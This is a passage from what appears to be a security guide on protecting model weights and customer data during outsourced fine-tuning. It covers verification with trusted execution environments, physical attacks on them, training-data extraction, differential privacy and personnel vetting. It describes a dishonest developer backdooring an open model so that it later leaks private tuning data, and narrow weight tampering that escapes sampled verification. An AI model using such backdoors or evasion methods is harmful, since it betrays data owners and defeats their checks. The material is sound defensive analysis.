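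AFTune divides a fine-tuning run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few training steps. During training, the provider stores the inputs and outputs of each block and sends their hashes to the customer, so it cannot change these records later without the hashes failing to match. The customer chooses which blocks to check, and a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the provider's premises repeats them, so the weights stay with the provider. The checks start from the customer's own data and a hash of the original model, which the provider must publish before the contract begins.

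Recording all this slowed full fine-tuning by 11 to 28% for a 14-billion-parameter model and by 18 to 36% for an 8-billion-parameter one, depending on block size. Adapter training took 13 to 17% longer. Most of these tests used a simple optimizer. Using AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer, raised the overhead for the smaller model from 21% to 33% at the same block size, because there was more to record.

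If a share f of the blocks is wrong and the customer checks k blocks at random, the chance of finding at least one wrong block is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 1% of the blocks are altered and the customer checks 300, the chance of checking at least one altered block is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The formula assumes that the run has far more than 300 blocks. The test run on the 8-billion-parameter model had only 128 at a typical setting, so the customer could have checked them all.

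The job in the running example is much longer. Suppose that the model has 80 layers, that the 500 million tokens form 250,000 examples, and that the engineers train on 16 examples at a time. With four layers and eight steps per block, one pass through the text has about 39,000 blocks. These are the chances of catching a provider that altered some of them:

| Blocks altered | 300 checked | 3,000 checked |
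|---|---|---|
| 1% (about 390) | 95% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% (about 39) | 26% | 95% |
| One block | 0.8% | 8% |

AFTune is good at catching a provider that skips work, because skipping affects many blocks. Jin and colleagues calculated that, for their short run, checking 5% of the blocks would give a 99% chance of catching a provider that skipped half of the training steps. AFTune is worse at catching narrow changes, which someone planting a backdoor has good reason to choose. In the same calculations, a provider that altered a fifth of the model's weights at a single step would escape almost half the time, even if the customer checked 30% of the blocks.

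The customer can improve the odds by deciding what to look for. To find out whether somebody has added poisoned examples, it should check the first few layers, where the data enters the model. When a provider had replaced 10% of the examples, concentrating on those blocks raised the chance of catching it from 36% to 98%, with half as many checks. The customer should choose the blocks only after the provider has sent all its hashes, so that the provider cannot avoid them.

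Checking one block of an adapter run took 41 seconds for the 14-billion-parameter model, so 300 checks would take about three and a half hours one after another. A 70-billion-parameter model would take longer, but several TEEs can share the work. Storage is harder to manage, because the same adapter run left 151 GB of records for 2,048 examples, which would mean about 18 TB for 250,000. Most of these records are activations and gradients calculated from the customer's data, so the customer should treat them as confidential and have the provider delete them after the checks.

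Jin and colleagues chose this approach partly because they consider it impractical to run a whole tuning job in a TEE. In their test, tuning a small image model took 31 times as long in a TEE. But their TEE ran on CPUs with 16 GB of protected memory, and the newer results on B200s show that a TEE can now hold a much larger job. A customer whose main concern is confidentiality should look for a provider that can run the whole job in a TEE before choosing AFTune.

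### Attacks by people who can touch the machine

A TEE is only as reliable as the chip that provides it, and the draft SL5 standard identifies several weaknesses in Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Thiergart and colleagues want a GPU to protect itself even when the rest of the server is hostile. Blackwell's memory isolation and code checks depend on a TEE in the CPU, so an attacker who defeats the CPU's protection may also be able to bypass the GPU's. Blackwell also has gaps in its protection against physical and composition attacks.

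Under the draft, the GPU should control which parts of its memory the host can reach and keep its own keys out of the host's reach. It should also detect tampering wherever readable data exists, including in the computing cores, and perhaps respond by wiping the data. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, already removes the owner's need to trust the CPU. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether suitable chips will arrive in time for their 2028 or 2029 target.

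In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed why these weaknesses matter with TEE.fail, an attack that works against Intel's and AMD's TEEs on servers with DDR5, the current type of memory. The attacker needs physical access to the server and, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), control of the core of its operating system. The equipment costs less than $1,000, according to CyberInsider.

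The attack exploits the processors' use of deterministic memory encryption, in which the same data in the same place always looks the same when encrypted. An attacker who records the memory traffic can recognise repetitions and work out secrets from them. According to The Hacker News (2025), the researchers recovered cryptographic keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP on fully updated machines, including some that sign attestation reports.

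Anyone who steals a signing key can forge attestation reports, which makes the theft worse than exposing the contents of one machine's memory. SecurityWeek reports that the stolen keys can also compromise Nvidia's GPU protection, letting an attacker run AI workloads without a TEE. A host that did this could send forged reports that passed both owners' checks. The owners would then release their decryption keys, and the host's staff could read the weights and the text.

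Two other attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, had appeared a few weeks before TEE.fail, but they worked on servers with older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail also works on newer servers, so buying them is not sufficient protection. According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix, so owners cannot expect a software update to solve the problem.

Some attacks don't require physical access to the machine. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, a 2023 software attack on AMD's SEV-SNP, and HyperTheft, which extracted model weights in 2024 by observing patterns in encrypted data. In February 2025 Google found a flaw in how AMD's processors check updates to their own internal code. Chip makers can often fix such flaws with an update, and attestation lets an owner withhold keys from a machine that lacks the update.

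Physical attacks require access to the hardware, so an administrator who works remotely still cannot read a protected job. This rules out most of the host's staff as a threat. A technician with both administrator rights and access to the racks might be able to read one, and the attack's $1,000 cost is within the budget that RAND assumes for an amateur. The owners therefore need to ask the host about locks, cameras and who may open a server, much as they would without a TEE. It also helps if the host never gives one person both kinds of access.

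The owners can also register the identities of particular chips in a data centre they have inspected, and accept attestation reports only from those chips. An attacker who extracts a signing key from a server bought elsewhere then can't use it to forge a report that the owners would accept. This doesn't help if somebody at the host tampers with one of the registered machines.

With those precautions, a TEE is a sensible addition for an owner planning for SL3 on rented machines, but it isn't enough for SL4 or SL5. RAND strongly recommends TEEs at those levels, though only ones that resist physical attack, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain. The makers of today's chips don't promise that resistance. An owner whose model warrants that much protection should keep it on machines in a building the owner controls.

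## Protecting training data that the tuned model remembers

Network barriers and protected chips keep people away from the training files during tuning, but the tuned model's weights retain some of the training text, even if the only new weights are in a small adapter. Anyone who receives the adapter or can query the tuned model may therefore obtain some of the data. DLBox can stop developers from deliberately writing records into the weights, but ordinary training also stores records there unintentionally.

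Because the tuned model can remember its training data, the access plan for the 12 engineers has a gap. Five of them can use the customer's text in training runs without opening it, but they see 50 of the tuned model's answers after each run. Over 200 runs, they see 10,000 answers, any of which could contain a customer's details. The outbound cap doesn't prevent this, because a phone number takes up only a few bytes.

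### Extraction and membership inference

Models memorise some details because general patterns can't predict everything in the training text. A model can learn the pattern of how letters to customers usually end, but it can only get better at predicting a phone number by storing the digits.

Extraction means recovering training text from the model. In a targeted attempt, the attacker knows the words that come before the secret, such as the opening of an email, and has the model continue them. In an untargeted attempt, the attacker lets the model generate text freely and searches the output for real records.

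Membership inference reveals only whether a particular record was in the training data, and the attacker must already have the record. Revealing this can still do harm if the dataset covers, say, patients of an addiction clinic. The attack works because models tend to give higher probabilities to text they have trained on. Researchers usually measure its success by the AUC, the chance that a random record from the training data scores higher than a random record from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, 2026) cites attacks on LoRA adapters that reached an AUC of about 0.77 by comparing the tuned model with the original.

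### How much researchers have recovered

Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, trained LoRA adapters for two small models on emails from Enron, a bankrupt energy company. The data contained 14,500 ordinary emails and 2,000 with a phone number, some of which appeared several times. The researchers then gave each model the text before the number and checked whether it produced the right digits:

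| Copies of each number | Phone numbers tested | Recovered from Llama-3.2-1B | Recovered from Qwen-2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,000 | 335 (34%) | 448 (45%) |
| Two | 250 | 94 (38%) | 152 (61%) |
| Three | 250 | 170 (68%) | 219 (88%) |
| Four | 250 | 163 (65%) | 225 (90%) |
| Five | 250 | 184 (74%) | 236 (94%) |

An attacker could also often tell which numbers were right, because the models assigned higher probabilities to correct numbers than to wrong ones. Probability alone separated the two with an AUC of 0.91.

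In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) tested how often private data must be repeated before a fine-tuned model reveals it. They added 800 email addresses and phone numbers to 75,000 other examples, repeating each between 1 and 50 times. Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B revealed at least half of the values that appeared 10 times, while Gemma-3-1B reached half only at 50 repetitions. VaultGemma-1B, whose developers had used a privacy-preserving method for its original training, never reached half.

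The two studies tested the same Llama model, so the difference must come from the data or the training. Enron's emails have been public for years, and the models may have seen some of them before, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026), attempts to extract Enron emails from another model, LLaDA-8B, almost always failed before tuning. After five passes through the data, 18 to 35% of the extracted text was correct. Noor and colleagues also used a low learning rate, which probably made the model remember less of the data. A data owner who doesn't control the training settings should plan for the higher figures.

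Adapters look safer against untargeted extraction. In *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, Wang and Li (2025) tuned GPT-2 models on scientific papers, had each model write 1,000 passages, and checked them with plagiarism-detection software. With full fine-tuning on 20 copies of each paper, the software flagged more than half of the passages as paraphrases. With LoRA, it flagged almost none, whatever the model's size or the number of copies. But 1,000 passages are a small sample of what a model can write, and plagiarism software checks for whole passages, so it can miss a single phone number. An adapter may also leak little to an attacker who knows nothing about the training data, yet still complete a customer's letter for someone who knows how it begins.

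Most of these experiments used models with 1 to 2 billion weights, and larger models may remember more. Al Sahili and colleagues tried to extract passages from the models' original training data. They recovered 20% of the passages from a model with 125 million weights and 71% from one with 6 billion. The passages came from a benchmark whose creators had chosen text that was fairly easy to extract.

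Tuning can also expose text from the model's original training data, which is a risk for the weight owner. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes how a researcher fine-tuned ChatGPT through its public interface and recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles. If a weight owner has trained its model on one customer's confidential records, engineers who tune it for another customer might be able to extract them.

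### When the original model is a trap

The developer of the original model can make extraction much easier by tampering with it before anyone tunes it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* that a dishonest developer could hide a backdoor in a published model, wait for another organisation to tune it on private data, and then recover much of that data just by querying the tuned model. They tested models with 3 to 32 billion weights. In the best realistic case, they recovered 76.3% of the 5,000 questions in the tuning data word for word. The figure rose to 94.9% when they knew how the questions began. With one 7-billion-weight model, tampering raised the share of questions recovered from 9% to 40%.

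The tampered models performed as well as normal ones on general tests, so an ordinary quality check wouldn't expose them. Probing for the backdoor failed if its designer had disguised it. Tuning for longer could make the leak worse. Differential privacy, a training method that limits each record's influence, reduced the leak but often made the model much less useful.

Zhang and colleagues traced the weakness to a common default setting that trains the model to predict users' questions as well as the answers. Training on the answers alone should remove most of the problem for questions, but it doesn't protect secrets in the answers. The data owner should also ask where the original model came from and who has changed it since. A TEE keeps the host from reading the training text, but if the weight owner supplies a tampered model, the model will still memorise the text for the weight owner to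 collect later.

### Leaving data out

The surest defence is to remove details that the task doesn't need, because a model can't repeat data it was never trained on. A model that drafts replies to complaints has to learn the tone and the company's rules, but it doesn't need account numbers. The data owner can delete those numbers before sharing the text, which also keeps them from the outside engineers who read the records.

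Some tasks need specific facts, such as a customer's current balance. The owner can keep them in a database and have the software look up the relevant entry when someone asks. The database can check who is asking, and the owner can correct or delete an entry without retraining the model.

### Removing duplicates

Repetition makes a record easier to extract, so the next step is to remove extra copies. Al Sahili and colleagues' Llama model leaked about 946 of the 2,000 phone numbers. If every number had appeared only once and leaked at the single-copy rate of 33.5%, the total would have been 670. That reduction of nearly 30% is worthwhile for such a simple measure, but a third of the numbers would still be exposed.

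Software that looks for identical documents will miss the most common kind of repetition, which is the same sensitive value appearing in different documents. For example, a customer may put the same phone number in 50 different letters. The data owner therefore has to count how often each sensitive value appears and remove or replace the frequent ones. Each pass through the data also repeats every record, so the engineers should stop training once the results stop improving.

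### Replacing names with codes

If pseudonymisation gives the same customer the same code every time, the model can still learn that two letters concern one person. The data owner should pseudonymise the data and keep the table that links codes to people away from the engineers and the tuning machines.

Software won't find every identifying detail. The 2 GB of text would hold a million records of 2,000 characters. If each record contained three identifying details, the tool that Bing and colleagues tested would miss about 132,000 of those details. The text around a code can also identify the person, for example if a letter describes them as the only dentist in a village. Segal and colleagues cite research in which attackers used such context to reconstruct removed details with high accuracy. Pseudonymising reduces the harm from a casual leak, but the data owner should still treat the text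 as confidential.

### Using synthetic records

The data owner can also keep the real records and supply invented ones that resemble them. The engineers can then open any example themselves when they suspect that a bad record has spoiled a run, instead of having to ask a colleague.

The quality of the substitutes depends on how the data owner makes them. Records written from templates are safe but lack the odd mistakes and rare cases that make real data useful. A language model trained on the real records can write more realistic ones, but it can also copy real records into its output, exposing them again. Researchers have therefore proposed using differentially private training for the model that writes the synthetic text.

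### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can change the result of training. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ by one record. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here exp(ε) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power ε (epsilon). If ε is 0.1, adding or removing a record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.1. If ε is 5, the factor can reach about 148. A smaller ε therefore means more privacy. The second number, δ (delta), is a small allowance for cases where this limit fails. It should be well below one divided by the number of records, because otherwise a method that published one random customer's record in full could satisfy the definition.

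To see what ε means for membership inference, imagine an attacker who initially thinks it equally likely that a record was or wasn't in the training data. Ignoring δ, the most certain the attacker could become is exp(ε) ÷ (1 + exp(ε)):

| ε | Greatest possible certainty |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 5 | 99.3% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

The usual way to achieve this is DP-SGD, which changes each training step. The software calculates a separate gradient for each example and shortens, or "clips", any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, which keeps an unusual record from having an outsized effect. It then sums the gradients, adds random noise and adjusts the weights. With a training interface, the weight owner's server has to do the clipping and add the noise, because the gradients stay there.

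Clipping alone isn't enough. Noor and colleagues' Llama model leaked half of the values after 50 repetitions with clipping, compared with 10 without it. For Gemma-2-2B, the number rose from 10 to 20, but Gemma-3-1B didn't improve by this measure. When noise was added as well, at an ε of 5, none of the four models leaked any values, even after 50 repetitions. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) tested the same Llama model and found that membership inference fell close to guessing at an ε of 10. The study used a small model because DP-SGD takes a lot of computation, so its result is weak evidence about a model with 70 billion weights.

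These results are much better than the formula guarantees. At an ε of 5, the formula would still allow an attacker to become almost certain that a record was in the data, and the guarantee covers only one record at a time. If a customer appears in 50 records, that customer's limit is 50 × 5 = 250, which provides no protection. Noor and colleagues' success at 50 repetitions therefore applies only to the attacks they tried, and a better attack might reveal more. The data owner can get a stronger guarantee by removing duplicates before tuning or by having the software treat all of one customer's records as a single unit.

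Repeated runs on the same data also weaken the privacy guarantee. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the basic rule that the ε values of separate runs add up. If the engineers see results from 200 runs at an ε of 5 each, the total is 1,000. More careful accounting gives a lower figure, but it is still better to test settings on public or invented text and use the real records for one final run. The same paper explains that later processing can't weaken the guarantee unless it uses the original data again. A data owner can therefore train a model privately once, use it to generate synthetic records, and let the engineers use those records as often as they like.

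### What privacy costs in accuracy

The best recent measurement of the cost comes from Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They used LoRA to tune GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on 20,355 Wikipedia articles. Of these, 355 were articles about AI and science from after the model's original training. The tuned models then had to write those articles from their titles, and an automatic checker compared each claim with the real article. These are the average shares of claims that it judged correct:

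| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Tuned without differential privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

A loss of 2.5 to 6 percentage points is large compared with the gain from ordinary tuning, which was only 4 to 5 points. On the AI articles, less than a fifth of that gain remained at an ε of 16 and none at an ε of 8, although the loss at 16 was not statistically significant. Human graders also found more false and unsupported claims in the output of models tuned with differential privacy.

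The loss is hard to avoid because the training software cannot distinguish a rare fact from a personal secret. Ramesh and colleagues found that a fact had to recur several times before a privately trained model learned it. Differential privacy is therefore better suited to teaching a style, a format or a common pattern than to teaching facts that appear in only one or two documents. Synthetic records from a privately trained model may likewise have the right tone but get details wrong.

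Differential privacy also substantially reduced model performance in other tests. *JUMP* (2026) measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for each next token, so lower is better. Tuning on scientific papers gave a perplexity of 4.7 without differential privacy, 7.9 with an ε of 10 and 18.7 with an ε of 1. The AUC of the strongest membership attack fell from 0.675 to 0.514 at an ε of 10, and a stricter setting hardly reduced it further. *DP-FedLoRA* (2025) tested methods for several organisations to tune a model without pooling their data, and one method's score on a reasoning test fell from 40.9% to 25% at an ε of 25.

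Differential privacy can also damage a model without worsening its perplexity. Ramesh and colleagues found that their private model often had better perplexity on the science articles while getting more facts wrong. An owner considering differential privacy should therefore test the model on the actual task.

If outsiders can query the model but never receive its weights, the owner can instead filter its predictions. Segal and colleagues combine two tuned models so that a token gets a high probability only if both models give it one. In an example of the underlying rule, a token that gets a 91% chance from one model and 10% from the other ends up with 15%. A secret that only one of the models has memorised is then unlikely to appear in the output. They found strong protection against extraction with no visible loss of quality. This would suit the five training engineers, who see only answers,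 but anyone who obtained the adapters could run them without the filter.

### The Pentagon's plan to train on classified data

In March 2026 *MIT Technology Review* reported, citing a US defence official, that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. At the time, models could process classified documents but were not trained on them, according to The Decoder. Training would take place in data centres accredited for classified work. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. The Pentagon intended to test the models on unclassified data first.

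Those conditions mainly control who can see the data during training, and do less to control what people can learn from the model afterwards. When a model only reads documents, the software can check whether the user may see each one. Once the model has learned from them, the information is spread through the weights, which contain no record of who may see it. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* raises the concern that a model shared across the department could reveal secrets across units with different permissions. For example, an analyst cleared to see satellite images might get the name of an informant from another unit's reports.

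Fortune (2026) describes the government's difficulty as an extreme case of a problem that any organisation with confidential data faces. A bank that tunes one model on both its lending files and its staff records would have the same problem on a smaller scale.

The Pentagon has since expanded its use of AI on classified networks. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to deploy their models on secret and top-secret networks (DefenseScoop, 2026, *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*). In September an official said that the most advanced models would also spread to special access programmes, which have even tighter restrictions (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*). Neither announcement mentions training models on classified data, so it is unclear whether the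 plan has gone ahead.

Putting secrets into weights also makes it harder to change suppliers. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other companies' models by September, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use. A new supplier's model can use an existing database of documents straight away. But if the Pentagon had tuned a model on classified data, it would have to repeat the training on the new model and then guard or destroy the old weights, which would still contain classified information.

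An organization can keep units' secrets apart by training a separate adapter for each group of users with the same permissions and loading it only for members of that group. At 320 MB each, 100 adapters would take 32 GB, less than one four-bit copy of the 70-billion-parameter model. Each adapter would need the same classification as the most sensitive document in its training data. It would also train on only part of the data, so it would not learn patterns that appear only when two units' reports are combined.

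## Vetting people and granting, sharing and ending access

Loading a separate adapter for each group of users keeps secrets apart only if the right people are in each group. Enclaves and TEEs also depend on people to approve the training program, hold the keys and repair the machines. Under the enclave plan, none of the 12 outside engineers works directly on the 70-billion-parameter model, but three of them might have to if a fault is too urgent to leave until an employee is available. Before any of these three arrives, the owner has to decide how far to trust her, what she may open and how her access will end.

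### Five levels of vetting

In Thiergart and colleagues' scheme, the company assigns every position a sensitivity level before it vets anyone, including developers from outside firms. The five levels run from SenL-1, for ordinary corporate access, to SenL-5, for the custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", which resembles the long form for US security clearances. The company can check the answers only against sources that private employers may lawfully use.

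| Level | Vetting | Obligations added |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Background form and basic checks | Confidentiality agreement, acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Background form and deeper checks | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | The same, plus interviews with the person and with referees | Notice of travel, acceptance of two-person authorization |
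| SenL-5 | The same as for SenL-4 | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving |

The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. The US government's rules for cloud services require rescreening every five years for top secret clearances and every ten years for secret clearances, according to Cloudaware's *PS-3 Personnel Screening (L)(M)(H)*. But US agencies also enrol most positions in continuous vetting, which routinely looks for new information, according to the *PV Basics Fact Sheet*. The 84-day job ends about ten months before the company's earliest rescreening, so the rescreening intervals don't affect it.

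Vetting can also take too long for a short project. US agencies may let someone start work after a preliminary decision, and Thiergart and colleagues allow provisional access with extra safeguards. The engineer could start on the training interface, which doesn't expose the weights, while the checks for direct access continue.

### How much vetting can achieve

Vetting works best against people with warning signs in their past, such as an earlier theft or a concealed job with a competitor. A candidate a state has prepared for the role would probably have a clean record. RAND considers such people hard to detect and says government clearances are an imperfect defence against them. Edward Snowden held a top-secret clearance and worked for a contractor when he copied files from the US National Security Agency in 2013.

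Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private vetting may be too weak against the states that SL5 is supposed to stop. The revised rule in the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* sets out two routes. A company can form a formal partnership with the government, which would give the strongest assurance but might require a new law. It can also use the five levels without the government, though they would work much better if the government shared information.

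An ordinary client can't get security clearances for people just by applying. In the United States, RAND explains, a government agency has to sponsor the applicant, and the applicant's duties must require access to classified information. Work on a company's secret model doesn't normally meet that condition. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving AI developers more access to government vetting programmes. That might help a large developer, but a small tuning firm would probably still have to rely on private checks.

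The case for private vetting rests on expert judgement, so the effect of vetting is hard to quantify. Suppose vetting halved the invented 1% chance that each engineer steals or leaks the model. If all 12 engineers could reach the weights, the chance of at least one loss would fall from 11% to 6%. Removing nine people's access without vetting anyone would reduce it to 3%, and doing both would reduce it to 1.5%, so vetting is still worthwhile for the few people who keep their access.

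### What a client can learn about another firm's employee

The engineer's employer normally holds her personnel file, and the client has no general right to read it. The client can ask for the names of everyone who will work on the job, and for confirmation that the supplier carried out the agreed checks. The US government controls on which Thiergart and colleagues base their draft include such a list, so that the client can verify the screening. They also suggest reviewing who owns the supplier, because vetting the engineers is of limited use if a competitor controls their employer.

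To get more personal information, the client usually needs the engineer's cooperation and a legal basis for asking. Under US federal law, an employer generally needs a worker's written permission to get a background report from a screening company. The EU's data protection law restricts the use of criminal records. Rules also differ between US states. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure how much monitoring California's privacy and background-check laws and Illinois's biometric privacy law would allow. They also haven't settled how to screen people outside the United States to an equivalent standard.

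A screening company can collect the information with the engineer's consent and tell the client only whether she met the agreed standard. The client then has to trust the screening company's judgement but has no file of its own to protect.

### Privacy and fairness

A thorough vetting file can harm the person it describes. According to PolicyRisk's *Army Updates Privacy Rules for Security Clearance Records System*, the US Army's vetting records can include health history, tax information, polygraph records, foreign contacts and captured keystrokes. The Army may disclose them to contractors, other agencies and foreign police. A private company's file would probably contain less, but a list of someone's debts and relatives abroad would still help a blackmailer. The screening company can reduce this risk by asking only questions relevant to the engineer's access and deleting the answers once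 nobody needs them.

Vetting is hard to make fair. Questions about foreign contacts fall most heavily on immigrants and people with family abroad. At the highest of RAND's five levels for protecting know-how, only people with clearances from a single country may see certain insights. The argument for such rules is that a state can threaten relatives within its reach, but few people with relatives abroad face such threats, and screening for something rare produces many false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 candidates intended to steal, and vetting flagged half of them along with 5% of the honest candidates, it would flag 5 thieves and about 50 honest people. The owner should therefore treat a flag as a reason to ask more questions or offer work with less access, and let the candidate correct mistakes.

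Intrusive rules may also cause resentment, which is a motive for theft. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about measures that would hurt productivity and company culture. They generally disagreed about whether the benefits outweighed that harm for a particular company, not about whether the harm or the need for security was real. RAND introduces background screening at the third of its five security levels (SL3) and adds travel restrictions and reporting of relationships at the fourth. An owner planning for SL3 therefore has little reason to impose the fourth level's rules on the engineer.

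### One account for each person and task

The engineer needs an account in her own name. If five engineers share a login, nobody can tell which of them opened a file, and removing one means changing the password for the other four. She should log in with a hardware security key, a small device containing a secret that never leaves it. The device responds only to the genuine login page, so a fake page can't collect anything an attacker could use to log in. Hurel and colleagues recommend these keys for outside evaluators.

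A hardware key protects the login, but software commonly then issues a token, a digital pass that lets a program act for a user without a new login. In August 2025, Google reported that attackers had stolen tokens belonging to Drift, a chatbot that companies connect to their Salesforce customer databases. According to Hurel and colleagues, the attackers used the tokens to copy large volumes of data, which they searched for more passwords and access keys. Anyone with a working token can bypass the hardware key, so the engineer's tokens should expire within hours and work only from approved machines.

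Each engineer's account should give access only to what her current task requires, a principle known as least privilege. The access plan already separates the data engineers, who read the text, from the training engineers, who use it without opening it. The owner should also separate writing code from approving it, because an engineer who can sign her own program can bypass the review. Working directly on the weights should require a third role, which nobody holds permanently.

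RAND recommends "just-in-time" access for administrators. The engineer cites a particular fault and receives temporary access to the affected system, and that access ends automatically. With permanent access, she could reach the weights for all 2,016 hours of the 84 days. If she needs four hours for each of five faults, just-in-time access reduces that to 20 hours, or about 1%. A thief who stole her login could not use it to reach the weights the rest of the time. Time limits do less to stop the engineer herself, who could invent a fault, so somebody else has to check her reason.

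### Two-person authorization

The simplest form of two-person authorization is an approval workflow. An engineer requests access to the weights, and the software grants it only if a second person approves. However, whoever administers the software may be able to change this rule or create a second account to approve their own request.

Splitting the key removes the need to trust that administrator. The owner encrypts the weights and divides the decryption key among several custodians. In one common method, the key k is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis:

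y = k + ax

Here a is a random number that nobody keeps. Each custodian receives one point on the line. Many lines pass through any single point, so one custodian can't work out the key, but any two can draw the line and find it. If k is 42 and a is 7, the custodians at x = 1, 2 and 3 receive 49, 56 and 63, and any two of them can recover 42. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that a single point reveals nothing about the key.

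The machine that combines the shares has the complete key, and an intruder on that machine could copy it. Some forms of threshold cryptography avoid this by having each custodian's device do part of the decryption without assembling the key. RAND recommends threshold cryptography for the most sensitive secrets. It controls only the decryption of the weights, not what the engineer does for the next four hours, so the second person should watch the whole session and be able to stop it.

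Two people who work together can defeat either method. If each had a 1% chance of being dishonest, the chance that both were would be higher than the one in 10,000 expected for independent events, because a thief can recruit a partner and a sponsor can bribe two people. Colleagues may also approve each other's requests without reading them, and one malicious update could compromise both of their laptops. The owner should therefore pair the outside engineer with one of its own employees, who uses a separately managed machine. Thiergart and colleagues require at least one SenL-5 custodian to take part in any operation on the weights.

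Rotating the second person makes collusion harder to sustain. RAND also recommends compulsory holidays for people in powerful roles, so that a substitute has a chance to notice misuse. But adding custodians increases the number of pairs who could collude, from 3 pairs among three people to 15 among six. Three custodians are enough for an 84-day job and allow for one absence.

The evidence for two-person authorization is again expert judgement, and RAND introduces two-person access to know-how only at SL4. But two-person authorization for the engineer's five sessions would take only 20 hours of an employee's time, so it is worth using even at SL3.

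### Escorts in secure rooms

Some faults require someone to go to the machine. On SIPRNet, the Pentagon's secret-level network, entering the area around the equipment unescorted requires the same minimum clearance as logging in, according to STIG Viewer's *Validation Procedures for Security Clearance Issuance (Classified Systems and/or Physical Access Granted)* (2024). Canada has a separate screening for outsiders who enter restricted government areas but don't handle sensitive information, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Personnel screening*. A weight owner should likewise plan for cleaners and electricians, who may need to enter the room but never log in.

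In a room built to the SL5 draft, a SenL-5 employee would have to escort the engineer throughout, even if she had passed vetting for SenL-4. All her activities would have to be logged, and two authorised people would have to be present at all times. If the 12 engineers worked in such a room for 60 eight-hour days, two custodians would spend a combined 960 hours there.

An escort also has to understand the work. A security guard can stop the engineer from plugging in a memory stick, but probably can't tell a diagnostic command from one that copies the weights. It is safer for one of the owner's engineers to type the commands while the outside engineer advises.

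### When the supplier sends someone else

Suppose the engineer falls ill and her firm sends a freelancer. The owner hasn't vetted him, so he needs his own checks and account. The firm may be tempted to lend him her login to save a week, and a hardware key won't prevent this if she hands it over. Borrowed access can expose more than the job requires, as when a private chat group reportedly used a contractor's credentials to reach Claude Mythos Preview.

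Government screening systems cover individuals regardless of who employs them. The US Department of Energy's *Personnel Security* order applies to employees of both contractors and subcontractors, and even people with a clearance may see only the information they need for their work. In Canada, a supplier's security officer must confirm that each applicant is eligible, including subcontractors' staff. An officer who requests a screening without a valid reason puts their own clearance at risk. A private client can apply the same principle by giving accounts only to people it has approved by name, whatever the contract says about subcontractors.

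### Closing the accounts

The engineer's access should end automatically on day 84 unless somebody renews it. She may leave her firm earlier without the owner hearing about it, so her account should also close after a week without use. Hurel and colleagues recommend automatic expiry, a termination checklist and searches for dormant accounts.

Closing her login may not end her access, because during the job she may have created access keys or scheduled programs that run under another account. Hurel and colleagues describe access to computing infrastructure as the "hardest to detect and revoke". The owner therefore needs a record of what she created, and should replace any shared password or key that she could have seen. RAND also recommends collecting her devices, confirming that she has no project data in personal accounts and reminding her of her confidentiality agreement, though she will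 still know what she learned on the job.

### Accounting for copies and destroying them

If each of the 200 tuning runs saved ten checkpoints, the project would leave 2,000 of them, taking up more than 4 TB. Any of them may carry traces of the customer's text. The training software should record each checkpoint's hash and location when saving it. At the end, an employee can compare that list with the files on the disks and backups, keep the final adapter and delete the rest.

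RAND lists three ways to clear storage. Overwriting leaves the device usable but can miss spare areas of a solid-state drive. Physical destruction is more certain but impractical if other customers' data is on the same drive. The third is cryptographic erasure, which means destroying the key to encrypted data. Destroying one key can erase all 2,000 checkpoints and their backups if the software encrypted every copy with that key and nobody has kept a copy of it.

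Deletion is much harder to prove on another party's machines. The customer's 2 GB of text is on the weight owner's machines, so the customer has to rely on the weight owner's word. A certificate listing the serial numbers of destroyed drives is evidence only about those drives. An inspection can't rule out another copy, since 2 GB fits on a phone. The customer could ask the weight owner for a random passage from the file, but failure to produce it wouldn't prove deletion, because the weight owner could be hiding a copy.

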